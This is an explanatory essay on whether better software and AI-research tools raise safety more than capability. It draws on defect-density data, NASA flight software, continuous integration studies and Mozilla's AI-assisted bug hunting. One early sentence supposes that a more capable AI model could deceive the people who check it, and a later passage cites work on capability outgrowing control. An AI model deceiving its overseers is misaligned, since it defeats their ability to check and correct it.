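# Whether better engineering tools have improved safety more than capability, in software and in AI research

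## The question and how to measure it

In software engineering, tooling means the software and methods that people use to build, test, inspect or measure other software. It includes programs that run ten thousand tests overnight, written procedures for reviewing a colleague's changes, and compilers, which translate a programmer's text into instructions that a computer can run. Machine learning has its own tooling for training AI models, recording how each training run went, looking inside a model and scoring what it can do. Most tooling has two effects. A good set of tests catches errors, and programmers who trust the tests also change more code in a day. Whether tooling has done more to reduce dangerous errors or to speed up the building of new things is an empirical question that is surprisingly hard to answer.

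A defect is an error in a program, or in its requirements, that can make the system do the wrong thing. A residual defect is one still present when the software goes into use. Engineers often report defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code, but the figure means little unless they also say when they found the defects. For one release of telephone-exchange software, testers found 3.49 defects per thousand lines in function testing, while 0.20 appeared in operation, a seventeenfold difference, according to figures in Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*.

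Feature velocity is the rate at which a team delivers working changes or new functions. Software is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or destroy a vehicle or industrial plant, as with flight controls.

In AI, capability research is work on making systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes an early statement of this aim, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2014 call for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Work or tools meant for safety can also increase capability, and the reverse, which is called spillover. For example, a model that reasons better may be better at avoiding harmful answers, but also at deceiving the people who check it.

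### Why the order of arrival matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument for caring about the balance between protective and dangerous technology in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors to be developed before biological weapons spread, and defences against hostile nanotechnology before many independent powers have the means of attack. He considered developments neutral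 for security if they help attack and defence equally, with an exception for those made by countries "we identify as responsible".

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea in terms of relative timing, and the journal version of the paper renames the approach *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their model case is climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce harm by replacing more polluting ones. They distinguish defensive, safety and substitute technologies. Rough equivalents in software are, respectively, a scanner that spots attacks, a check inside the product that stops an unsafe command, and a programming language that replaces a more error-prone one. Technologies are not always this easy to classify, and Nielsen found that well-informed people disagreed about which ones count as protective.

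Toolmakers mostly work on the half of Bostrom's proposal that calls for speeding up beneficial technology. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, think this is usually the better half to work on. Almost everyone welcomes faster progress on something beneficial, whereas slowing other people's work is adversarial. Speeding something up is also easier because one team can do it alone, but if one developer abandons a risky project, another may take it over. This reasoning assumes that the tool speeds up protective work more than risky work.

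### A formula for the difference

The differential effect of a tool, D, is its proportional gain in safety minus its proportional gain in capability or output:

D = Δln(safety) − Δln(capability)

Here Δln is the change in a quantity's natural logarithm, which depends only on the ratio of its later value to its earlier one. A doubling gives ln 2, about 0.69, whether the quantity went from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. Safety and capability can therefore be measured in different units. D is positive when safety has grown by the larger factor, zero when both have grown by the same factor, and negative when capability has grown by the larger factor.

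Suppose a team adopts a new testing system. Before the change, its releases had 1.0 residual defects per thousand lines, and it delivered ten working changes a week. Afterwards, its releases have 0.5 defects per thousand lines, and it delivers thirteen changes a week. The safety measure has to rise when defects fall, so we use the number of lines per residual defect. This doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, a gain of 0.69 in natural logs. Output grows by a factor of 1.3, a gain of 0.26. The difference, D, is 0.43, so the tool has improved safety more than capability.

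The answer is only as reliable as the measures of safety and capability it compares. If the team had counted lines of code instead of working changes, they might have reached a different result for the same tool. Alignment research has no accepted equivalent of lines per defect, so for AI the comparison will often show only which of the two improved more and roughly by how much.

### Three readings of "more"

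A claim that tools have helped safety "more" can refer to the rate of defects per unit of output, to total harm, or to the gap between what systems can do and what anyone can assure, meaning show by test, proof or inspection to be safe enough. The same tool can lower the defect rate while increasing total harm and widening that gap.

| One year's work | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
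| Lines of code delivered | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Residual defects per thousand lines | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Residual defects delivered | 100 | 150 |
| Lines the team can check to its own standard | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Lines delivered without that check | 20,000 | 140,000 |

This tool is excellent judged by defect density, which it has halved. But the team now writes three times as much code, so its users receive 150 residual defects a year instead of 100. If safety is measured as lines per defect and capability as lines delivered, D is ln 2 − ln 3, or about −0.41. The total number of defects is density multiplied by lines, so with these two measures D is positive exactly when the total falls. Density alone doesn't show whether the total has fallen, which matters because programs tend to grow as tools improve.

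A defect count only approximates harm. One defect in a brake controller can do more harm than a thousand in a photo album app, and some of those extra 200,000 lines may prevent accidents that used to happen. A fair measure has to include how severe the failures are, how many people they affect, and what the new functions replaced.

Total harm depends on how long a hazard rate lasts, just as it depends on output, so a lower monthly rate does not guarantee less harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI development and finds that a lower hazard rate can add up to more danger if it lasts for more months. When safety research in the model is only a quarter as productive as in the fitted case, a risk ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. That figure comes from one model and one way of scaling hazards, and a different model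 or scaling can reverse the direction of the effect.

In the table, the team's checking capacity doubles, but the gap, meaning the amount of unchecked code, grows sevenfold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the corresponding condition for AI, that the gap between capability and control widens when capability grows faster than control. This condition concerns absolute growth, so the gap can widen even when D is zero. If the team had doubled both its output and its checking, it would have delivered 200,000 lines and checked 160,000. The checked share would have stayed at 80 percent, but the number of unchecked lines would have risen from 20,000 to 40,000. If the unchecked lines do the damage, that increase matters more than the unchanged percentage.

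### When both sides speed up

A tool that doubles the speed of both safety research and capability research has a D of zero and would count as neutral in Bostrom's sense. It keeps the ratio between the two speeds the same but leaves fewer years before the dangerous capability arrives.

Suppose a capability is ten years of research away. The safeguards against it need six years of research, then three years of field trials that no tool can shorten, so they are ready in year nine, a year before the capability arrives. If everyone's research speed doubles, the capability arrives in year five. The safeguards now take three years of research, but the trials still take three years, so they are ready in year six, a year after the capability arrives.

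The result depends on how much of the work on each side the tool speeds up. If the safeguards needed nine years of research and no trials, they would be ready after four and a half years, and the margin would shrink from a year to six months. If four of the capability's ten years were spent building power stations and six on research, it would arrive after seven years, and the original safeguards would keep their full year's margin. In each case, doubling the speed of research cuts the margin by half the difference between the research years remaining for the capability and those remaining for the safeguards.

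In real projects, both safety and capability work include fixed steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists testing, standards and institutional adaptation among the things that can slow a response, and hardware and experiments among those that can slow capability development. It also notes that existing safeguards may still be adequate when new capabilities reach deployment faster than people can assess them and respond, because the safeguards may already cover the new behaviour or the developer may delay deployment.

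Better tools can also change which steps count as fixed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, raw research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine the work. Its example is a team of AI agents that lets one project use more computing power productively at once. Such a tool helps most when a problem splits into pieces, and much less when each step depends on an earlier result or concept.

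The value of the lost years depends on what people would have done with them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) sketches a model in which people develop remedies that can make a harmful technology safe, at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology spreads. Slower scaling then gives people more time while the problem is still comparatively easy to fix. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose that a funder weigh the benefit of having a useful tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if advanced AI came later. They expect an automated negotiation tool to have very little effect on timing because it is far from the core of AI progress. Tools that automate research could have a substantial effect on timing, which D does not capture.

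### The detection trap

All of these measures need a count of defects, but a team can count only the defects it has found. If a program contains 1,000 defects and a detector catches 20 percent of them, the team finds 200 and misses 800. A better detector that catches 60 percent finds 600, and once the team has repaired those, 400 remain instead of 800. But the old detector would also find 600 defects in a program that contained 3,000, and would miss 2,400. A rise in known defects from 200 to 600 can therefore mean that the program has become much safer or much less safe.

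Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security defects a month in its Firefox web browser throughout 2025, according to figures that Simon Willison transcribed from Mozilla's chart. The number rose to 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains the increase. Mozilla's engineers had built a system in which an AI model looks for a defect in a given part of the code, then writes and runs a test case to confirm it. The April total included 271 defects that the system had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. At least one defect in Mozilla's published sample was 20 years old and another was 15, so the increase reflected better detection rather than a sudden decline in the quality of new code. The counts do not show how many defects remain, and Mozilla wrote that it had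 not yet found them all.

Even the count of known defects depends on how vendors record them. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found defects under three CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for publicly listed vulnerabilities. It has since begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety defect it finds internally, which can multiply the published total even if the browser's code stays the same. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because vendors don't have to assign the numbers to vulnerabilities they discover themselves.

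The number of defects found in software can depend on how hard people looked for them, a measurement problem older than AI. In two releases of telephone software, Fenton and Ohlsson found that the modules with no defects after release had accounted for 93 and 77 percent of the defects found before it. Two replications contradicted this result, with shares of 13 to 36 percent in three projects and 2 to 26 percent in the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues examined. A plausible reason for the conflict is that none of the three studies had data on testing effort. As *New Directions*, a text on software metrics, points out, a module that reveals many defects in testing may simply have been tested very thoroughly. Galinac Grbac and colleagues also describe two successive projects that had the same developers and tools but gave inconsistent results. The researchers who studied those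 projects traced the inconsistency to differences in review and testing effort.

An investigator can avoid this problem by running the same checker over the old version and the new. The investigator can also plant known defects and measure the fraction the checker catches, which gives an estimate of p, at least for defects that resemble the planted ones. Failures in service are the most direct evidence, but they are rare in safety-critical software, and collecting enough of them to compare one tool with another can take years of operation.

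## Software growth and the defects that remain

The number of defects a program still has when it goes into use depends on how much code the team wrote, how many mistakes they made along the way and what share of those mistakes they caught:

residual defects = size × defects introduced per thousand lines × (1 − share removed)

A team that writes 100,000 lines of code with 20 defects per thousand lines introduces 2,000 defects. If reviews and tests remove 90 percent of them, 200 remain. If better tools raise that share to 99 percent, only 20 remain. But if the team then writes a program ten times larger, it introduces 20,000 defects, and 200 remain after 99 percent are removed. The customer receives as many defects as before the tools improved, even though defect density has fallen from 2 per thousand lines to 0.2.

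Real projects introduce and remove defects in stages. Dvorak (2009), in *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity*, reproduces an example from a 1992 conference paper, with all figures in defects per thousand lines:

| Stage | Carried in | Introduced | Removed | Carried out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requirements | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Design | 2 | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Coding | 5 | 46 | 26 | 25 |
| Testing | 25 | 1 | 24 | 2 |

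This project introduces 76 defects per thousand lines and removes 74 of them, or 97 percent. Because so few remain, a small change in testing can have a large effect on the residual density. If testers caught 25 defects per thousand lines instead of 24, it would halve from 2 to 1. Preventing mistakes can help nearly as much. If a better programming language halved coding errors from 46 to 23 per thousand lines, and reviewers and testers still caught the same shares, about 1.1 defects per thousand lines would remain.

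The formula always holds for defects already counted, but using it to forecast assumes that the two rates stay constant as the program grows, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the five telephone-software releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, overall density ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 defects per thousand lines, so one release gives only a rough idea of the next. Within a release, a module's length was a poor guide to how many defects it had, with a correlation between 0.06 and 0.37, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

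### The growth of flight software

Flight software runs aboard a spacecraft and handles jobs such as steering, landing and recovery from faults. NASA commissioned Dvorak's study in 2007 because engineers had blamed flight software for problems on various missions. The study team found that the software on missions from 1968 to 2005 had grown about tenfold every ten years. Mariner 6 had the equivalent of 30 lines in 1969, Voyager had 3,000 in 1977, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had 545,000 in 2005. Crewed spacecraft went from 8,500 lines on Apollo to 470,000 on the Space Shuttle and 1.5 million on the International Space Station, but the team put less trust in that trend because it had only three data points.

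If a team's code grows tenfold per decade, the team has to cut its defect density by 90 percent every ten years to keep the number of remaining defects constant. If it always makes the same number of mistakes per line and catches 90 percent of them in the first decade, it has to catch 99 percent in the second and 99.9 percent in the third.

The growth rate depends a lot on the starting point. It is about fifteenfold per decade from Mariner 6 to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and about sixfold from Voyager to the same orbiter. Mariner 6 is an odd baseline because its backup control system was built into the hardware, as Gerard Holzmann, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, points out in *Software Safety*. Some of the growth since then comes from software taking over functions once performed by hardware or people. Military aircraft went through the same change. According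 to Dvorak's study, software provided 8 percent of the functions available to the pilot of an F-4 in 1960 and 80 percent in an F-22 in 2000.

Software did not grow at every centre. Missions at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center from 1997 to 2009 had between 28,400 and 149,500 lines of code, with no trend. The study team found no trend at the Marshall Space Flight Center or the Applied Physics Laboratory either. Goddard's engineers had expected this, because many of their science missions resemble one another, but they expected much more software on LISA, a planned mission in which three spacecraft would fly in formation at precisely measured distances. All the centres could presumably buy much the same compilers and testing tools, so the difference in growth between them suggests that the ambition of the missions determined how fast software grew.

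Lines of code are also a poor measure of what software does. Some projects count comments, purchased libraries or automatically generated code, and others leave them out. Dvorak's study gives 1.7 million lines for the F-22 in one place and 2.5 million in another. It gives 545,000 for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, but Jolly, the spacecraft's chief systems engineer, gives 250,000 in *Is Software Broken?*. If the orbiter had 100 residual defects, its defect density would be 0.18 per thousand lines by Dvorak's count and 0.40 by Jolly's. Jolly adds that the earlier Mars Global Surveyor did similar work as an orbiter with 113,000 lines, so code can double without adding much function.

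### What a careful process leaves behind

Holzmann estimates that a good development process leaves 1 to 10 residual defects per thousand lines of code and a great one leaves 0.1 to 1. Going from the worst of the good processes to the best of the great ones cuts the defect rate a hundredfold, which would offset two decades of growth if code size increased tenfold each decade. Flight software grew at that rate for nearly four decades, so even this improvement would not have kept its total number of defects from rising.

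In an appendix to Dvorak's study, Holzmann calculates that even at the best of these rates, 0.1 defects per thousand lines, a program of a million lines has 100 defects that show up after delivery, plus others that never do. He then applies a rule of thumb that each class of severity contains a tenth as many defects as the milder class below it. About 90 of the 100 would be harmless and easy to work around, nine would be of medium severity, and about one would be major. He thinks this roughly matches the records of large uncrewed missions such as Cassini. If the proportions hold, a program of ten million lines would contain at least ten potentially fatal defects.

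Holzmann was more worried about minor defects that combine. A hundred defects give 9,900 possible pairs in which one defect follows another, and a thousand give 999,000. A program ten times larger with the same defect density therefore has about a hundred times as many pairs, and nobody has time to test them all.

He thinks this is how NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor. An update reached only one of the spacecraft's two computers, and a later correction went to the wrong place in memory and corrupted an unrelated setting. Months later, a routine movement of the solar panels triggered a fault. The spacecraft went into safe mode and turned, exposing its batteries to the sun. The batteries overheated, and the fault-protection software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging. The spacecraft could not point its antenna at Earth to get help, because pointing it required the corrupted setting.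 The spacecraft was lost within hours, although each problem was minor and the fault protection had worked as designed.

Estimates of typical defect density vary too much to establish a trend. Bugayenko's *Defects Density* quotes the programmer Steve McConnell's 2004 figure of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered software. The consultant Capers Jones presented a table of US averages for software quality in seven talks between 2000 and 2013. DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* shows that every number in the table stayed the same, so the talks do not provide a series of measurements over time.

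### Defects and failures

A defect hurts people only when it causes a failure, meaning that the running software does the wrong thing. In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, Fenton and Neil reviewed methods for predicting defects from a program's size, complexity and test results. They concluded that nobody yet knew how defects relate to failures, and they warned against treating defect density as a failure rate.

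Defects differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Ladkin (2005) describes a study by Edward Adams of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned defects that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation.

Suppose a program has ten defects. One causes a failure every month, and the other nine each cause one every 5,000 years. Removing the nine rare defects cuts defect density by 90 percent, but users will notice no difference. If the team instead removes only the frequent defect, density falls by 10 percent and users can expect the next failure in about 550 years. A tool that is good at finding rare defects can therefore greatly reduce defect density while doing almost nothing for safety, unless the rare failures are the catastrophic ones.

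Fenton and Neil (1999) went further in *Software metrics*, writing that a module's defect density before release "tells us worse than nothing" about its quality. They based this claim on Fenton and Ohlsson's result for telephone software, which both replications contradicted. But the gap between defects and failures doesn't depend on that result.

The number of residual defects still sets an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate. Bloomfield (2002) describes a theory in which a program released with N defects has an expected failure rate of no more than N/(eT) after operating for a time T, where e is about 2.718. This assumes that engineers repair each defect the first time it causes a failure. A defect that would fail often has almost certainly been repaired by time T, and one that fails very rarely adds little to the rate. The defects that add most fail about once per T, and each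 adds 1/(eT). After 10,000 hours, a program that started with 200 defects will on average fail no more than once every 136 hours, and one that started with 20 no more than once every 1,359 hours, though the true rates may be far lower.

### Business software since 1980

The longest series on ordinary software is in *Long Term Trends in Software Development* by QSM, a company that sells tools and services for estimating software projects. It covers more than 10,000 business projects, such as payroll and billing systems, that went into use from 1980 onwards. The projects got much faster and somewhat more reliable, but each release became much smaller. The last column below shows how each measure would have changed if it had simply followed the amount of new and modified code.

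| Measure | 1980s | Recent projects | If proportional to code size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average code per release (1980s = 100) | 100 | 33 | 33 |
| Average schedule, months | 16.5 | about 7 | 5.5 |
| Average effort (1980s = 100) | 100 | about 50 | 33 |
| Median time to a defect after release, days | 3.5 | 5.4 | 10.5 |

If schedules grew in proportion to code size, smaller releases would explain more than the whole fall in schedules. This assumption probably overstates their effect, because a project with a third of the code usually takes more than a third of the time. If schedules grew with the square root of size instead, the average would have fallen to 9.5 months, and smaller releases would explain about three quarters of the improvement. Teams also overlapped design with coding more than they used to, which accounts for some of the rest.

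Effort fell less than the amount of code did, so teams now spend about 50 percent more hours on each new line. QSM's productivity index, which also accounts for schedule, peaked in the 1990s and has been flat since 2000. Larger projects tend to score higher on this index, so the move to smaller ones may have hidden a real gain. QSM also suspects that repairs for the year 2000 date problem, which needed little original design, inflated the scores of the late 1990s.

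The reliability figures are the hardest to interpret. Projects after 2000 had a higher defect density before release, while the median time to a defect in the first month of use rose from 3.5 to 5.4 days. QSM concludes that teams have become better at finding defects before release, which is plausible. But a release with a third as much new code should have a third as many new defects and run about three times as long before one appears. It ran only 1.5 times as long, which, taken at face value, means the new code became less reliable per line.

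That conclusion would be too hasty as well, because recent releases contain a lot of reused code, which can have defects but isn't counted in QSM's size figures. Recent releases may also have more users. *Fault density so costly to calculate that few values are reliable* (The Shape of Code, 2017) explains that the more people run a program, the more of its defects they encounter. A modern billing system that thousands of customers use online could show its first defect sooner than a program from 1985 that ran overnight, even if the modern system's code were better.

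Only 44 percent of the projects in QSM's full database report defects, and more of them have done so in the last two decades than before. If careful teams are more likely to keep such records, the reliability trend partly reflects which teams reported. QSM's clients supply the projects, and the company accepts about 40 percent of those it receives in each update. QSM has a commercial interest in persuading customers that its database is a good basis for estimates, but no obvious interest in showing that reliability rose or fell.

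QSM measures what each release adds or changes, so smaller releases do not mean that business systems have shrunk. About two thirds of the projects that reported their type were enhancements of existing systems. Average size in function points, a measure based on what the software provides to its users, fell by 59 percent, almost as much as the 67 percent fall in lines of code, so more compact programming languages do not fully explain the decline.

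### Why growth absorbs the gains

If a team introduces 20 defects per thousand lines of code and misses a tenth of them, a customer who can tolerate 200 residual defects can have a program of 100,000 lines. If the team misses only a hundredth, the same customer can have a million lines. Similarly, if testing costs half as much, a manager can check twice as much code for the same money. Better assurance makes larger systems practical, and people who want more functions will build them.

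When a tool lowers defect density, the number of defects that remain also depends on how much the program grows in response. Suppose a tool cuts defect density to a tenth in a program that started with 200 residual defects. If the program stays the same size, 20 defects remain. If it triples in size, 60 remain, which is still most of the reduction. If it grows tenfold, there are 200 again, and if it grows thirtyfold, there are 600, three times the original number.

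Dvorak's study fits this account. At a NATO conference in 1968, experts worried about the reliability of programs with thousands of lines, and by 2009 NASA's engineers had similar worries about programs with millions. The study team credited much of the progress in between to better education and tools, and added that "our ambitions have also grown". The study quotes the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who predicted in 1975 that people would keep attempting systems "just within or just beyond our reach".

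Software also grew for other reasons. Processors became faster, lighter and cheaper, which made code the most economical way to add a function. Code is also the only part of a spacecraft that engineers can still change late in a project. When Jolly's colleagues tested the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, they found a hardware fault that could have cut off its power. They had no time to replace the electronics before the launch window, so they wrote extra software to detect the fault and recover from it. The extra code made the spacecraft safer, but a count of residual defects would reflect only the increase in the program's size.

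### The comparison with car safety

Economists have argued about a similar effect on the roads, called risk compensation or offsetting behaviour, in which people who feel safer may take more risks. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without these rules and compared it with the actual rate (Peltzman and Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*). His 1975 paper concluded that the rules had not changed the highway death rate, because more deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. In a longer study that year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he described the evidence as broadly consistent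 with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

Most later replies found that drivers offset less of the safety gain than Peltzman had estimated. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited research finding that seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. By contrast, *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found an effect large enough to matter, though its estimates were imprecise. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav)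 found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated.

On balance, drivers seem to have offset at most part of the safety benefit by taking more risk. Software growth may well offset more, because a driver can go only so much faster, while flight software grew by a factor of thousands. Drivers can also partly feel the added risk, whereas a manager who approves a larger program cannot see its residual defects and may believe that the risk has not changed. However, the extra functions can be worth having, and some, like the orbiter's fault recovery, are there to prevent accidents.

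The car research also shows that it is hard to identify a cause from totals. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests found offsetting behaviour but used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers responded to a particular device. The software series have the same weakness. NASA's missions became more ambitious while processors, training and tools all improved, and nobody recorded which tools each team used or what it would have built without them. In QSM's data, release size, project type, programming language and the share of teams reporting defects all changed over the same decades.

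Cohen and Einav could compare seat belt use and deaths across all US jurisdictions, which had different laws at different times. A comparable software study would follow many teams doing similar work, some of which adopted a tool earlier than others, and record both the software they delivered and how it failed in use.

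## Continuous integration and AI coding assistants

Continuous integration automatically builds and tests every proposed change to a program. It became popular with Extreme Programming, a development method of the late 1990s. Followers of the method combined their work every few hours because code written separately for weeks or months often did not fit together. Many open-source projects have since adopted continuous integration at different times, and researchers can use their public records to compare results before and after adoption. This comparison is fairer than those NASA's or QSM's figures allow. Similar records are beginning to appear for AI coding assistants, which write code from instructions in ordinary language.

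### One change from submission to merge

On GitHub, a website where people store and share code, anyone can propose a change to a public project. Yu, Vasilescu and colleagues (2016), in *Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, describe what happens next. Suppose a volunteer wants a calendar program to accept a new date format:

1. She edits her own copy of the program and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her edits into the main version.
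2. A continuous integration service makes a temporary copy of the main version, merges her edits into it and builds the program. If her code relies on a function that somebody deleted last week, the build fails.
3. The service runs the project's tests. One of them enters 29 February, which her code rejects. She finds out within minutes and fixes the mistake while she still remembers what she wrote.
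4. The core developers, who have permission to alter the main version, read her change. One of them notices that it confuses days and months in American dates, and she corrects that too.
5. A core developer merges the change.
6. Months later, a user abroad reports that some events appear a day late. No test covered other time zones, and the reviewers missed the problem. A developer repairs it and adds a test for it.

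The automatic build and tests save the core developers from trying out every proposal by hand, and the volunteer gets an answer without waiting for them. These checks also stop defects, but only those that break the build or fail a test somebody has already written. Yu and colleagues estimated from an informal sample that about 45 percent of failed pull requests included a test failure, while in the rest only the build failed. A program that doesn't build would rarely have reached users anyway, so catching those failures mostly saves time.

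Pull requests that fail the automatic checks are also somewhat more likely to cause problems after they are merged. Yu and colleagues traced later repairs back to the pull requests that had introduced the faulty lines. Those that had failed the checks had 31.5 percent greater odds of a later quality problem. If 10 percent of the other pull requests caused problems, about 12.7 percent of these would.

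### Before and after in 246 projects

In *Quality and Productivity Outcomes Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, Vasilescu, Yu and colleagues (2015) tried to measure how continuous integration affects both output and quality. From 1,884 active projects, they selected 246 that had used the Travis CI service consistently and had a substantial history before adopting it. They counted the pull requests each project merged and rejected every month, for a year before adoption and a year after. They then used a regression model to estimate the effect of continuous integration, controlling for each project's age, size, popularity, test code and number of active core developers.

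The researchers measured quality by counting bug reports, in which people describe suspected defects. Only 42 of the projects labelled their reports consistently enough to be used. The researchers separated reports by core developers, who often find bugs while working on the program, from reports by outsiders, who are more likely to run into them while using it.

Each coefficient in the model is a change in a natural logarithm, like the terms in the formula for D, so a coefficient of 0.187 multiplies the monthly count by e^0.187, or about 1.21. The ranges below follow from the published standard errors.

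| Monthly count | Coefficient (standard error) | Change | 95 percent range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Core developers' changes merged | 0.187 (0.049) | +21% | +10% to +33% |
| Core developers' changes rejected | −0.353 (0.076) | −30% | −39% to −18% |
| Outsiders' changes merged | 0.085 (0.045) | +9% | 0% to +19% |
| Outsiders' changes rejected | −0.232 (0.050) | −21% | −28% to −13% |
| Bugs reported by core developers | 0.392 (0.120) | +48% | +17% to +87% |
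| Bugs reported by outsiders | 0.164 (0.206) | +18% | −21% to +76% |

The paper correctly reports that merged changes from core developers rose by 20.5 percent, but it overstates both falls in rejected changes. It gives falls of 42.3 percent for core developers and 26 percent for outsiders, which are the increases that coefficients of plus 0.353 and plus 0.232 would produce. The coefficients are actually negative, so the correct falls are about 30 and 21 percent.

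Vasilescu and colleagues concluded that productivity rose "without an observable diminishment in code quality", but their evidence that quality did not suffer is weak. Their best estimate is that outsiders reported 18 percent more bugs, and the data are compatible with anything from 21 percent fewer to 76 percent more. The 42 projects averaged less than one such report a month, so the study could easily have missed a large change.

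D is just as uncertain. If we measure output as merged changes, and safety as merged changes per bug that outsiders report, the merged changes cancel out and D is minus the coefficient for outsiders' bugs. That gives −0.16, with a range from −0.57 to +0.24, so we cannot tell from the study whether continuous integration helped safety more than output or the reverse.

The 48 percent rise in core developers' reports is an example of the detection trap. Vasilescu and colleagues interpreted it as developers finding more of the existing bugs, which is plausible because automatic tests expose them. But the developers were also merging more code. If bugs grew in proportion to merged changes, a rise of about 23 percent in reports per change would remain, and either better detection or worse code could explain it. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that some projects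 may have adopted continuous integration because interest in them was growing or because they already cared about quality.

### More changes, but not faster ones

Continuous integration may not get changes to users sooner. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time*, Bernardo, da Costa and colleagues (2023) examined 162,653 pull requests in 87 projects. Only 51.3 percent of the projects delivered merged changes more quickly after adopting Travis CI. Of the 450 contributors they surveyed, 42.9 percent doubted that continuous integration affected delivery time.

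Guo and Leitner (2019), in *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time*, had already checked an earlier version of this result. They reanalysed the 87 projects, added 54 other adopters and found 28 similar projects that had apparently never used continuous integration. They gave those 28 a pretend adoption date 38 percent of the way through each project's life, the average point at which the original adopters had switched. Adoption made little difference to speed, since delivery became faster after the pretend date in 59 percent of these projects, compared with 48 percent of the original adopters and 58 percent of the new ones after they actually switched.

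Adoption did seem to increase volume. Both groups of adopters handled significantly more pull requests per release after switching, while the comparison group did not. The number of releases stayed about the same, so a merged change still had to wait for the next one, and how long it waited depended mostly on when in the release cycle it had arrived. This is better evidence of higher output than the 2015 study provided, although the comparison group had only 28 projects, and projects that reject a popular tool may differ in other ways.

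Bernardo and colleagues cite a study of 1,270 projects using a continuous integration service, in which about 60 percent committed code infrequently, even though frequent integration is the point of the practice. In *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality*, Santos, da Costa and Kulesza (2022) looked at how 90 projects used Travis CI over two years. Projects that committed and built code on more days merged more pull requests, but this may only reflect that they were more active overall. They also had more bug reports. The study's model predicts about 2.7 times as many for a project that builds every day as for one that builds every other day, but it doesn't adjust for the number of users or merged changes.

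Projects with fewer failed builds had fewer bug reports. By the model's estimate, a project whose builds never failed had about half as many reports as one with failures every day. Oddly, projects that took longer to repair a broken build also had fewer bug reports. Santos and colleagues suspect that these projects were less active, so fewer people were using them and reporting problems.

Reviews of this literature can make it look more favourable to safety than it is. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (Soares, Sizilio and colleagues, 2021) collected 101 studies and found 125 claims about effects in 38 of them. Twelve claims were about higher productivity or efficiency, and six were about "defect reduction". The reviewers put Vasilescu's finding that core developers discovered more bugs under defect reduction, after two of them disagreed about how to classify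 it and a third decided. Another paper under the same heading described its result as "finding more defects (defect reduction)". Both results are counts of defects found, so the detection trap applies to them too. Only five of the 38 papers had a control or comparison group.

Soares and colleagues also found two studies, both by the same researchers, in which developers said people trusted the tests so much that they stopped looking for what the tests might miss. A tool that catches some defects could plausibly let others through in this way, but the evidence is mostly opinion.

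### Coding assistants and the code they leave

Early AI coding assistants, such as the first versions of GitHub Copilot, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Newer ones, called agents, can read a whole project, edit many files, run the tests and try again if something fails. Results from one generation may not apply to the next, so interpreting a study requires knowing when its tools were released as well as when it was done.

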